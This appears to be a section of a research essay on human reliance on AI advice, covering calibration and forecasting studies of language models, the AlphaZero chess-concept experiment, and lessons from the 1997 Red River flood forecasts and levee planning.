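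Overall accuracy may also not show whether people follow good advice or resist bad advice. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) measures the two separately. To compare kinds of help, it had five groups of 20 people solve puzzles. One group had no AI, one saw only an AI's answer, and the other three saw the answer with either a written explanation, a heatmap or probabilities. The researchers chose puzzles so that the AI was right on six out of ten. With groups this small, a comparison between two of them would miss even a difference of 0.9 standard deviations about one time in five.

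### How much of the AI's information people use

Researchers can also measure how much useful information remains after people combine an AI's prediction with their own judgment. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) estimates how much a perfect decision maker could gain from seeing each set of answers. In one experiment, the AI's predictions contained about 65% of the value of all the available information. People's answers contained about 15% without AI and about 30% with it. Copying the AI would have preserved the 65%, so people lost more than half of that value when they adjusted its predictions.

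That does not mean people should always copy the AI, because they may know something it doesn't. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the AI's contribution as the value it adds to what the person already knows:

v(A | H) = v(H, A) − v(H)

Here v(H, A) is the value of the person's and the AI's information together, and v(H) is the value of the person's information alone. An excellent AI adds little if it repeats what an expert knows, while a weak one can add a lot if its information is new to the expert. Suppose a council will reject a treatment only if the chance of harm is above 50%, and the chance starts at 10%. A worrying report from a local doctor would raise it to 36%, and so would a worrying sign from the AI. Neither alone would change the vote. If the two are independent, together they raise the chance to about 74%, and the council should reject the treatment.

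If the AI had already read the doctor's report, however, its estimate and the report would not be independent. The chance might still be 36%, in which case a council that counted the report twice would wrongly reject the treatment. People can avoid this mistake only if they know what evidence the AI used, which is hard to explain when its hypotheses are illegible. The council member who subtracted 3 points for the building works faced a simpler version of this problem, since subtracting them was right only if the AI had not already accounted for the works.

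Prediction sets leave even more of the decision to people, who must choose from a list of answers. The list contains the right answer with a chosen average probability. A common method, conformal prediction, starts with cases whose answers the developers know but did not use in training. They score each right answer by how little probability the model gave it. With 99 such cases and a target of 90%, the 90th-lowest score becomes the threshold, and the list for a new case includes every answer that scores no higher. The guarantee holds if new cases resemble the old ones.

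Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that such a list does not show which of its answers is most likely, so people need their own way of choosing among them. They also warn that people mistake a guarantee about the average for one about the individual case. Lists could include the correct answer 95% of the time for eight-ninths of patients and 50% of the time for the rest, and still include it 90% of the time overall.

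The value of a list therefore depends on who reads it. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates two extreme readers: an expert who always recognises the right answer if it is on the list, and a guesser who picks from the list at random. If a list has five answers and one is right, the expert always succeeds and the guesser succeeds 20% of the time. Neither reader is based on measurements of real people, but a council reading a list of hypotheses it cannot understand would clearly be closer to the guesser.

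Hullman and colleagues also criticise the common practice of judging decisions by whether they turn out to be right. A doctor may correctly conclude that melanoma is the most likely diagnosis for a patient who turns out to have psoriasis. Even when psoriasis is more likely, testing for melanoma may be best because missing it would do so much harm. LeClerc avoided both problems by using expected costs, but could do so only because the chance of freezing was known and LeClerc had set the penalty.

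### When people cannot judge the hypotheses

In nearly all these studies, participants understood what the AI or the forecast was about, such as ice, strong wind or violence, even if they didn't know how likely it was. The experimenters also supplied the costs or decided which answers counted as correct. Nobody had to choose between options whose most important effects they couldn't describe, or tell an adviser how bad those effects would be.

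Probabilities helped the students because they knew what freezing would cost them, and descriptions helped the hotline participants because they could judge the calls for themselves. Neither advantage would carry over to an illegible hypothesis. A recommendation can still help people who don't understand the reasons for it, but the road-salting students abandoned a correct one after a few apparent failures. The most promising form of report for the council may be one that gives the expected outcome of each option and the probability of something people can observe, such as a rise in hospital admissions. The closest form the experiments tested was LeClerc's combination of advice and probabilities, which supports this proposal only indirectly.

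A modified road-salting game could test the idea more directly. Researchers could replace the chance of freezing with the probabilities of four hypotheses that have meaningless names. Some students would see only those probabilities, while others would see expected costs, a recommendation, or expected costs and a forecast of an event they could check. In some rounds, the reported costs could omit a harm that later reduced the students' real winnings, to test whether any form of report made students more likely to suspect an omission.

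Such a game would measure how people rely on reports they cannot fully understand. It would not test whether an AI can correctly translate its hypotheses into losses, because the researchers would have invented the hypotheses and would know exactly what loss each one implied.

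## Tests of language models as advisers and forecasters

In the modified road-salting game, researchers would supply the reports, but a real AI adviser has to write its own. To do that, it must estimate outcomes, recommend an option that fits those estimates, judge what is worth finding out, and forecast events that people can check. Researchers have tested language models on these skills separately, almost always on subjects that people understand.

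### Scoring a text by what readers can predict from it

It is easy to check the calibration of single answers with percentages attached, but advisers usually write paragraphs that contain many claims. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, judge a paragraph through its readers. They call a language model linguistically calibrated if people who read its text can make calibrated forecasts about related questions:

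P( the answer is y | a reader gives y the probability β ) = β

This must hold for every answer y and every probability β. Suppose doctors read a model's notes on many patients and put the chance of pneumonia at 60% for some of them. If the model is linguistically calibrated, about 60% of those patients have pneumonia. The definition seems well suited to illegible hypotheses because it depends only on what readers can do with the text, not on how the model arrived at it.

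Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, a small model that Meta released in 2023, in five steps:

1. They took trivia questions with known answers and turned each one into a request for a paragraph on the topic.
2. The model wrote many paragraphs for each request. A larger model summarised them in one paragraph, with confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared. If 90% of the paragraphs named the same band, the summary would name it with 90% confidence.
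3. They trained the small model to write such summaries directly.
4. A simulated reader, made from two other networks, used each new paragraph to list possible answers to the original question and give each a probability.
5. They rewarded the small model with the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the correct answer. This rule is strictly proper, so exaggeration doesn't pay.

Readers of the trained model's text, both human and simulated, made much better calibrated forecasts than readers of a version trained only to be factually correct, and their forecasts were at least as accurate. With simulated readers, the improvement carried over to science and biomedical questions, and to biographies, which the model had not been trained to write. The small model was about as well calibrated as methods based on GPT-4, although those methods were far more factually accurate.

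Band and colleagues told readers to ignore anything they already knew about the answer. Council members would draw on what they already knew, so they might count the same evidence twice. The reward also depends entirely on the questions in the training set. Nobody could have written a question about the unnamed harm under H3, so a paragraph about the water treatment would earn the same reward whether or not it mentioned that harm.

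Later work applied similar rewards to models that reason before they answer. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains that developers usually reward these models only for correct answers, so a confident mistake gets the same reward as a cautious one, and calibration can get worse even as accuracy improves. A method called RLCR adds a penalty equal to the squared gap between the model's stated confidence and the result, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A wrong answer loses 0.81 points at 90% confidence but 0.09 at 30%. Another method, DCPO, trains the confidence statement separately from the reasoning because the two goals can conflict.

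An adviser's forecasts concern the future, unlike trivia questions, which already have known answers. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (2025), Chandak, Goel and colleagues automatically turned daily news into forecasting questions and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on them. The model matched much larger commercial models at forecasting events from May to August 2025. Its calibration also improved on standard tests unrelated to forecasting.

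### Whether recommendations match stated probabilities

Good probabilities are of little use if the model's recommendation ignores them. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, tested this with choices between acting and holding back. If a needless action costs c₁ and a failure to act when necessary costs c₂, acting is better when the probability that action is needed is at least

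p* = c₁ / (c₁ + c₂)

In one case, a university must decide whether to offer academic support to a student who may drop out. Unnecessary support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, so the university should offer support if the chance of dropping out is above about 9%.

Yamin and colleagues drew 200 such cases from 20 public datasets. They first asked each model for a probability without mentioning any decision. Then, in a fresh conversation, they gave it the same facts along with the stakes of the decision, and asked for a probability and a choice. This separates two mistakes. The model may change its probability because of the stakes, or it may make a choice that contradicts the probability it has just given.

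When six small models answered without written reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their choices contradicted their own stated probabilities. Mentioning the costs also shifted those probabilities by roughly 16 to 24 percentage points beyond random variation. A council could not treat such a model's probabilities as separate from its values, the same difficulty Winsberg describes with human experts.

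Training reduced both problems. Yamin and colleagues trained each model on its own original probabilities and the choices that followed from them, so it learned to be consistent without learning new facts. After training, the three best models chose wrongly in fewer than 2% of cases when they reasoned in writing and the costs were presented in a familiar way. They did worse when the costs came in an unfamiliar form, such as a bet or an insurance policy, and some did worse than before training.

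Larger models have less need of such training. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: testing patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision. Smolin and Wilder then checked whether a single number per case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, could predict the answers:

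ln( P(act) / P(hold) ) = α + β × ln( z / (1 − z) )

Here z is the degree of belief, and α and β describe how the model responds to a particular question. For the most capable models, predictions based on z put pairs of cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time. A single probability requested from the best models had over 90% of the predictive power of all their other answers combined.

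Smolin and Wilder also presented the same decision in three equivalent ways: as an instruction to act above a 33% probability, as a statement that missing a real case is twice as bad as a false alarm, and as a bet that wins 2 points or loses 1. Weaker models often took the bet only at a higher probability, but this effect was largely absent in the strongest models.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) applied a stricter test to medical diagnosis. If a stated probability captures all the model's information about a patient's condition, also knowing the model's choice should not help predict the diagnosis. Stated probabilities often failed this test, though only slightly for the strongest models. When they fail, a council that received only the probability would miss information that influenced the recommendation.

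A model's answer can also depend on chance. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case five times and asked for a probability several times after each attempt. About half of the variation in the answers came from which line of reasoning the model happened to follow. A council should therefore ask several times in separate conversations and compare the results.

Researchers can also try to infer a model's values from its choices, but *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) points out that they need to know its beliefs first. If a model recommends a warning when it believes the chance of harm is 20%, it must consider missed harm at least four times as bad as a false alarm. If it actually believes the chance is 50%, the same recommendation implies only that it considers missed harm at least as bad. Bolker's theorem raises the same problem for comparing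 two AIs by their rankings.

A model whose choices agree with its probabilities is consistent, but it may still be wrong about the risk. Most of these tests also stated the losses in the question, so the model did not have to work out how bad an outcome would be for people who could not picture it.

### Choosing what to find out

To report the value of information, a model has to predict what a test might show and how the result would change the decision. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured a related skill, how efficiently a model chooses experiments. Its eight tasks come from AI research and include selecting training data and making a model resistant to malicious prompts. The model proposes an experiment, a separate AI writes and runs the code, and the model uses the results to choose the next experiment. It can use up to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip, within five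 days. Because the same AI does all the coding, a model gains no advantage from being a better programmer.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard. The experts worked with the same coding AI and under the same limits. They first spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about their field.

Claude Opus 5.5, from Anthropic, was 2.3 times as efficient as this standard. At that efficiency, a model would take about 17 hours to reach a score that took an expert all 40. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so it is fairly clear that the model has an advantage, but the size of that advantage is uncertain. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, and leaving that task out for everyone hardly changed the result. An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. Since December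 2025, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months, while the quality of their final results has doubled about every 15 months.

In the transcripts, the best human experts first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. This weakness matters for advice, since a city that also skipped the check might change its water treatment because of one lucky pilot study.

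TasteVal scores the experiments a model chooses, but it does not require the model to estimate what each one is worth. A report for the council would need that estimate in advance, and calculating it requires the probability of each possible result. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The best models' accuracy was about halfway between that of simply repeating the previous score and the maximum that random variation allows. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 think longer between experiments, it often wrote down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping an experiment early, which is close to what the council would need. This version was about 1.4 times as efficient as the ordinary one, although the difference could be due to chance.

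Models also seem to do better when they know the goal. In versions of four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid how they would score the results. Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the expert standard, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. Both models built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 4.5 mostly made its tests from its training data, and these often predicted the real scores poorly. Opus 5.0 often chose public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden test. An adviser would have to guess in a similar way if its council left an outcome off its list, and it might never see a final score.

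Some systems choose experiments by how much they would learn, without considering any decision the results might inform. AutoDiscovery, an automated research system, favours hypotheses that produce "Bayesian surprise", a large shift in a language model's beliefs after it sees the evidence. As in the water example, the most informative yes-or-no test may not help the council decide.

A second experiment by Yamin and colleagues tested whether models can identify when a decision lacks necessary information. In half of the cases, they removed one or both costs and inserted an irrelevant sentence of about the same length. In the student example, they removed the cost of unnecessary support and added that the intervention takes about 45 minutes. Before training, the six models that answered without written reasoning correctly identified which costs, if any, were missing in 11% to 43% of cases.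 After training, five of them did so in at least 93% of cases, and the sixth in 85%.

This is encouraging for consequence reports, because a model that notices a missing cost can ask for it before recommending anything. But the models only had to choose among four labels: one cost missing, the other missing, both missing, or neither missing. None of these labels covers the case where a whole kind of harm is missing from the council's list.

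### Forecasting against professionals

*FutureEval* is a series of tournaments run by Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events. Developers enter bots that forecast without human help, and professional forecasters answer some of the same questions. Most of the bots use language models with added steps such as searching for news. In the spring 2026 season, Metaculus scored 173 bots on 297 questions whose answers people could check within a few months.

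*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time (p = 0.935). The table shows how much the gap has narrowed.

| Season | Professionals' lead over the best bots (points per question) |
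|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places in a combined ranking, down from nine in the spring. The selection of bots also mattered, since a team of all 274 lost to the professionals by about 12 points per question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result from a separate test against superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records.

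Most of these questions are about what will happen, while the council needs to know what would happen under each treatment. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports from conversations with people at the institute that models did significantly worse on conditional questions in a test about a year earlier. The people Alexander spoke to expected models to improve gradually but thought they were still behind the best superforecasters on such questions, and are preparing a new test.

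Even a correct conditional forecast may mislead the council, because cities with bad water may be more likely to adopt new treatments. An AI can allow for this by forecasting many combinations of background conditions and comparing cases that differ only in the treatment. Checking the answer is hard because nobody sees what the other treatment would have done. The institute is therefore using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see both results.

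### Outcomes that nobody would ask about

Someone has to think of each question in a forecasting tournament and decide how to settle it, so the questions cover only events that people can describe and consider worth asking about. If two AIs made identical forecasts on 300 such questions, but only one knew about the harm under H3, they would receive the same score and the council would have no reason to prefer the better-informed one. More questions would not help if they came from the same source. Chandak and colleagues automated question writing, but journalists had still chosen which events to cover.

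Some evidence suggests that skill carries over to unfamiliar subjects. Band and colleagues' training on trivia improved calibration on biomedical questions, and Chandak and colleagues' training on news improved it on other tests. A forecaster that has learned to recognise its own ignorance may do so on new subjects too. But people wrote those tests as well, and success does not always carry over even between subjects people understand. Alexander notes that leading human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In summer 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, but it has since solved one.

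Forecasting tournaments could test this more directly by having models write some of the questions. Each model would list overlooked outcomes of a decision, and some years later judges would assess which ones had mattered. This would reward a model for noticing harms only if people eventually recognised them.

### Teaching grandmasters ideas from a chess program

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and it learned things its users had no concept for. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched its internal activity for patterns linked to particular plans. They kept a pattern only if it contained information absent from human games and another AI could learn to use it from examples.

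Four grandmasters, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, then tried to learn these ideas without verbal explanation. They first attempted puzzles based on three or four of AlphaZero's concepts. Next, they saw AlphaZero's moves for those positions and part of its calculations. Finally, they attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The table converts the reported percentages into numbers of puzzles.

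| Grandmaster | Correct before seeing AlphaZero's moves | Correct on new puzzles afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together, they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop only to provoke a pawn move, which later makes it worthwhile to give up the queen. The grandmaster given this puzzle had chosen a more natural bishop move but called AlphaZero's idea clever after seeing it. That player at first solved none of the four puzzles on this concept, but later solved two of four new ones.

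The evidence is limited because the second set of puzzles may have been easier and no comparison group practised on ordinary puzzles. The players also did not always learn the concepts. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle about valuing space above material, then rejected the corresponding move in a later puzzle on the same concept. Players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but played something else.

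Still, the results suggest that experts can learn some machine concepts that nobody has put into words by studying examples alone. A council might learn about an unfamiliar harm in a similar way, by studying many cases. But the grandmasters could see the whole board and work through AlphaZero's moves to see why a plan succeeded, and the rules of chess defined winning for both. The council cannot observe H3 directly, and no rule establishes how bad its effects are.

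The way Schut and colleagues selected concepts also made success more likely. They discarded any concept that another AI could not learn from examples, so the grandmasters may never have seen AlphaZero's most alien ideas. Consequence reports are most needed for hypotheses that people could not learn from examples.

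## The record of institutions that advise through consequences

Few of the experiments on forecasts and advice involved important stakes. Weather services, flood forecasters and water planners have advised people about real storms and floods for decades, and most of those people cannot follow the models behind the advice. This record is weaker evidence than an experiment because nobody can repeat the same flood with a better report and compare the results, but it shows how people used reports when their homes were at risk.

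### From what the weather will be to what it will do

Traditional forecasts give a wind speed or a depth of rain, while impact-based forecasts describe what the weather may do, such as block roads or cut off electricity. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather and climate, has promoted impact-based forecasts since it published guidelines in 2015. In WMO's *Impact-based forecasting informs anticipatory action*, Cyrille Honoré, one of its directors, credits better warnings with reducing deaths over the past 50 years and blames the remaining unnecessary deaths on people's poor understanding of what the weather could do to them. However, experiments on impact warnings have had mixed results.

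To forecast impacts, a weather service needs to know who and what is in the way (exposure) and how easily they come to harm (vulnerability). A two-metre storm surge does little on an empty coast but can kill people in a low-lying town. Meteorologists rarely have this information themselves. WMO (2015) describes understanding impacts as a challenge that weather services share with disaster reduction and civil protection agencies. In a second part of these guidelines, added later, WMO draws on research into exposure and vulnerability and stresses dialogue between scientists and users.

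Somebody must also decide how much damage justifies a warning. Weather services usually agree on these thresholds with the agencies that will have to respond. This seems sensible, because how many fallen trees count as serious is partly a value judgment, and a road authority is better placed to make it than a meteorologist.

A single regional threshold still cannot suit everyone. The National Research Council's *Completing the Forecast* (2006) describes people who suffer damage when the wind reaches 30 miles per hour. A forecast of 25, or even of 23 to 27, gives them no reason to act, but some would pay for protection if they knew there was a modest chance of winds above 30. The Council therefore wants forecasters to supply probabilities, so that people can apply their own thresholds. It cites a retrospective study of large Californian reservoirs, in which using a range of seasonal forecasts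 instead of a single one raised annual hydroelectric revenue by 9.5% and cut wasteful spillage by 40%. But reservoir managers are unusually well prepared to use probabilities, because they know what the water is worth.

Impact-based forecasts are also harder to check, because instruments can measure wind speed but not disruption. WMO strongly recommends that weather services develop monitoring tools and networks to check these forecasts. A successful warning may also prevent the damage it describes and then look wrong, as in the example of the boil-water notice. An AI adviser would face the same trade-off, because forecasts are often harder to verify the closer they come to what people care about.

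### The 1997 Red River flood

The Red River of the North runs between Grand Forks, North Dakota, and East Grand Forks, Minnesota. Blizzards in the winter of 1996–97 left a huge snowpack in the area. On 13 February, the US National Weather Service warned of "severe" flooding, meaning the river could match or exceed its record. A week later, the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds flood defences, asked the Weather Service for numbers.

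The next outlook, on 27 February, forecast that the river would peak at 47.5 feet if no more rain or snow fell, and at 49.0 feet if a normal amount fell. The record, set in 1979, was 48.8 feet. The forecasts were useful at first, because the Corps used them to obtain $8 million for early flood protection. According to *1997 Grand Forks Flood By The Numbers* (2022), a fact sheet from the federal disaster agency FEMA, the city's earthen levees could protect it up to 52 feet, which was 49 feet plus a 3-foot safety margin.

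The table shows how the forecasts changed, according to a timeline from the National Weather Service.

| Date in April 1997 | River height (feet) | Predicted crest (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| 3rd | 18.1 | 49.0 |
| 6th | 35.7 | 49.0 |
| 14th | 43.7 | 50.0 |
| 17th, midday | 49.6 | 50.0 to 50.5 |
| 17th, evening | 50.9 | 51.5 to 52.0 |
| 18th, morning | 52.0 | 53.0 |
| 18th, evening | 52.6 | 54.0 |
| 22nd | 54.35 (actual crest) | |

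On 3 April, the forecasters saw from the river model that the crest might be well below 49 feet, but they were reluctant to lower the figure. A blizzard on 5 and 6 April then brought more precipitation than they had assumed in the outlook. They needed about a week to assess its effects, and meanwhile they kept repeating 49 feet. They stopped adding "with normal precipitation" because that condition no longer held, so the public saw the same number without the assumption behind it.

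Corps construction crews received an alert on 16 April to raise the levees to 54 feet, but they ran out of time. The levees failed when the river was between 51.6 and 53.0 feet. About 90% of the 52,500 residents of Grand Forks evacuated, and the flood damaged 83% of the city's homes. The *Executive Summary* of the National Weather Service's review estimates the damage at $3.6 billion in and around the two cities, though other sources give lower figures. The summary attributes no deaths directly to the flood.

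### How people understood "49 feet"

The review team interviewed people who had used the forecasts. The National Weather Service's *Service Delivery* chapter explains that the higher outlook figure was roughly a median, so the river had about an even chance of reaching it. East Grand Forks had an outlook in 12 of the years from 1980 to 1997, and the river reached or exceeded the higher figure in six of them. But many people thought the lower and higher figures were the minimum and maximum.

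People also disagreed about the later crest forecasts. Some read them as exact, some read them as a ceiling, and some allowed for an error of 2% to 10%. Even someone who added 10% to 49 feet would have prepared for only 53.9 feet.

Repeating the number made it seem more certain. It also made some people complacent, because the city had survived a flood only 0.2 feet lower in 1979. As the forecasts rose in small steps, crews kept preparing to add "just one more foot" to the levees until it was too late to move their resources to critical buildings or neighbourhoods on higher ground.

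Later reviews disagree about how much the forecasters were to blame. The National Weather Service found that its staff had generally qualified their forecasts, but that many users still thought the forecasts were more precise than they were. The National Research Council, citing a 1999 study by Pielke, concluded that the crest was well within the typical error of such forecasts, and that neither the public nor other federal agencies had been told about that error. Both findings can be true if the qualifications were vague. From "with normal precipitation", readers can tell that the crest could be higher, but not whether to expect one extra foot or five.

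Todhunter (2011), in *Caveant admonitus*, blames forecasters for communicating the uncertainty poorly, decision makers for misunderstanding it, and both for concentrating on the most likely outcome without properly considering the worst case. The outlook's format encouraged this neglect of the worst case. According to the National Weather Service's *Forecasting Methodology* chapter, forecasters prepared one scenario with no further precipitation and one with a normal amount, but none with more than normal.

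### Whether a consequence report would have helped

A consequence report would have given the city the probability that the river would rise above the levees and the damage to expect if it did. This would have been more useful than a predicted crest height, but only if the forecasters had estimated their uncertainty well.

River forecasters predict how much water will flow past a point, then convert the flow to a height using a rating curve based on past measurements. The National Academies' *Case Studies*, part of a study of the Corps's methods, describes how engineers estimated the error in this conversion. In an analysis that did not include the 1997 flood, they assumed that heights at large flows varied around the curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 feet. When they added the flood, the figure rose to 1.55 feet.

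As a rough calculation, suppose that 49 feet was the median, errors followed a bell curve, and the conversion was the only source of error. The chance of the river rising above 52 feet would be about one in a billion with the smaller standard deviation and 2.6% with the larger one. If such a flood caused $3.6 billion of damage, the expected loss would be less than $4 in the first case and about $95 million in the second. The real chance was higher than either figure because the flow was uncertain too.

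A consequence report based on the smaller standard deviation would therefore have been dangerously reassuring. City officials could have understood it fully without noticing the mistaken assumption. The errors in past outlooks would have been a better guide.

Other experts had information that could have improved the forecast. The National Weather Service later examined a gap of about 3.8 feet between the river height its forecasting method gave and the actual height. It attributed 2.0 feet to the way water behaves in such a flat river, 0.8 feet to bridges, and 0.4 feet to an early peak in the flow that the model missed, leaving 0.6 feet unexplained. The forecasters' reference form for East Grand Forks did not describe the city's five bridges. The Corps had drawn up a rating curve that covered larger floods, but it was for a project the Corps never built, and the forecasting centre did not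 normally receive studies of unbuilt projects. According to the National Weather Service's *NWS Operations* chapter, city engineers also had useful knowledge of local conditions but were too busy fighting the flood to pass it on.

### Who should judge the uncertainty

After the flood, forecasters began describing uncertainty in stronger terms and using the Red River as a case study, according to MPR News' *Lessons from the flood* (2007). MPR News' *Forecasters project major Red River flooding* (2009) reported an outlook that gave the river a 50% chance of reaching 38.6 feet at Fargo, another city upstream. But *Uncertainty in River Forecasts and Implications for Emergency Management* (Hoss, 2013) found that emergency managers still received a single expected height for each of the next four days, although the error could be several feet.

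One obstacle is that users want different things. In the interviews after the flood, some asked for a single best estimate and others for a full set of probabilities. Some wanted a range but said they would use only its highest value, and others wanted a range only if it was narrow.

Another obstacle is responsibility. Michaels (2014), in *Probabilistic forecasting and the reshaping of flood risk management*, points out that a manager must either close a floodgate or leave it open, however uncertain the forecast. If forecasters supply a probability instead of a prediction, the manager may have to judge the uncertainty and take the blame for a mistake. Emergency managers also worry that low probabilities will discourage people from following warnings. To succeed, an evacuation may have to begin a few days before a storm, when the chance that it will strike a particular area may still be below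 20%.

The council would still have to make this judgment if an AI reported a 30% chance of harm, but not if it recommended an option. With a consequence report, the council and the AI's developers could blame each other if the decision went badly.

### Starting from a plan and looking for failures

The forecasters at Grand Forks first predicted the river's level, and the city then prepared for that level. Two methods of water planning reverse this order.

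Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed a method called robust decision making. Planners and the people affected first agree on the options, the uncertain factors and the measures of success. Analysts then use a computer model to test a plan in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, without first deciding how likely each future is. They look for a simple description of the futures in which the plan fails, such as "rainfall drops and demand grows quickly", and then ask whether those conditions are likely enough to justify changing the plan. They can revise the plan and repeat the test.

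Decision scaling, developed by Casey Brown and colleagues, is similar but concentrates on climate. Planners set a threshold for acceptable performance, such as how often a reservoir may fall short of demand. They vary temperature and rainfall in a model of the water system to find the climates in which performance drops below the threshold. They then use climate projections to estimate how likely those climates are.

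Both methods are useful when experts disagree about probabilities, because the experts may still agree about when a plan would fail. An AI could report the water decision in a similar way. If the relative credences of H1, H2 and H3 stay the same, the new treatment is better as long as the probability of H4 is below about 14%. The AI's credence in H4 is 10%, so a fairly small error would change the choice. The council would not see this from the expected score of +2.

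### Choosing new defences for Grand Forks

After the flood, the Corps compared three heights of levee and a diversion channel to carry some of the water around the two cities. It used conventional risk analysis, but its results, which the National Academies set out in detail, can illustrate the steps of the two newer methods. The table names each levee after the flood it was designed for. A "100-year flood" has a 1% chance of being equalled or exceeded in any year, and the 1997 flood counted as a 210-year flood. The last column assumes that the annual risk stays the same for 50 years.

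| Option | Chance of containing a flood like 1997's | Annual chance of exceeding the design | Chance of this at least once in 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50-year levees | 25.3% | 0.86% | 35% |
| 100-year levees | 61.9% | 0.36% | 17% |
| 210-year levees | 87.7% | 0.10% | 5% |
| Diversion with 100-year levees | 98.9% | 0.02% | 1% |

Applying decision scaling to the 210-year levees means finding the flow at which they become more likely to fail than to hold. They have an 87.7% chance of containing a flow of 136,900 cubic feet per second and a 48% chance at 169,000, so the turning point is slightly below 169,000. Historical records suggest that a flow of 169,000 or more has a 0.2% chance of occurring in any year. If climate change doubled that chance, the turning point would stay the same, and planners would need to revise only the probability of such a flow.

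The diversion was safer by every measure in the table, but the Corps also considered economics and the environment, and it recommended the 210-year levees. A rough calculation shows how economics could favour the levees. The diversion reduces the annual chance of exceeding the design by 0.08 percentage points. If each such flood caused $3.6 billion of damage, the diversion would prevent about $2.9 million of damage a year on average. Someone who counted only this damage would reject the diversion if it cost more than that each year. If they gave flood losses double weight, they would pay up to $5.8 million a year.

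The same calculations could also support different choices, depending on which flood the planners used to test reliability. The Corps wanted each levee to have about a 90% chance of containing the flood it was designed for. The 50-year levees passed this test with 92.5%, but the much safer 210-year levees narrowly missed it with 87.7%, because they had to contain a larger flood. If the test had been a 90% chance of containing a flood like 1997's, only the diversion would have passed.

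### Where the comparison with an AI fails

Officials in Grand Forks did not need to understand rating curves to use a flood forecast, just as the council does not need to understand H3. But other people did understand rating curves, so after the flood reviewers could trace most of the 3.8-foot gap to the slope of the river, the bridges and the missed peak, and recommend improvements. If an AI's forecast of hospital admissions failed because of an illegible hypothesis, the council would know the size of the error but might never learn its cause. It could ask a second AI to investigate, but would have to trust that AI's explanation.

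Outsiders could also challenge how the planners framed the decision. Anyone who read the Corps's figures could see that the diversion was safer and ask why the Corps had not recommended it. Residents could point out that the table left out something they cared about, such as living behind a floodwall. Critics of the flood forecasters could see that a heavy-snow scenario was missing, because everyone knows what heavy snow is. The council had no such common knowledge to help it notice that a report left out the unnamed harm under H3.

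The newer planning methods also depend on shared concepts. They work because planners can describe the conditions for failure in terms of rainfall, demand or flow, then ask hydrologists and climate scientists how likely those conditions are. Outside experts can't assess a statement like "The treatment fails if H4 is true." The AI might be able to name an observable sign of H4 for the council to monitor, such as an unusual reading in the pipes. But the council would depend on the AI to identify the right sign, and the damage might already have been done by the time it appeared.
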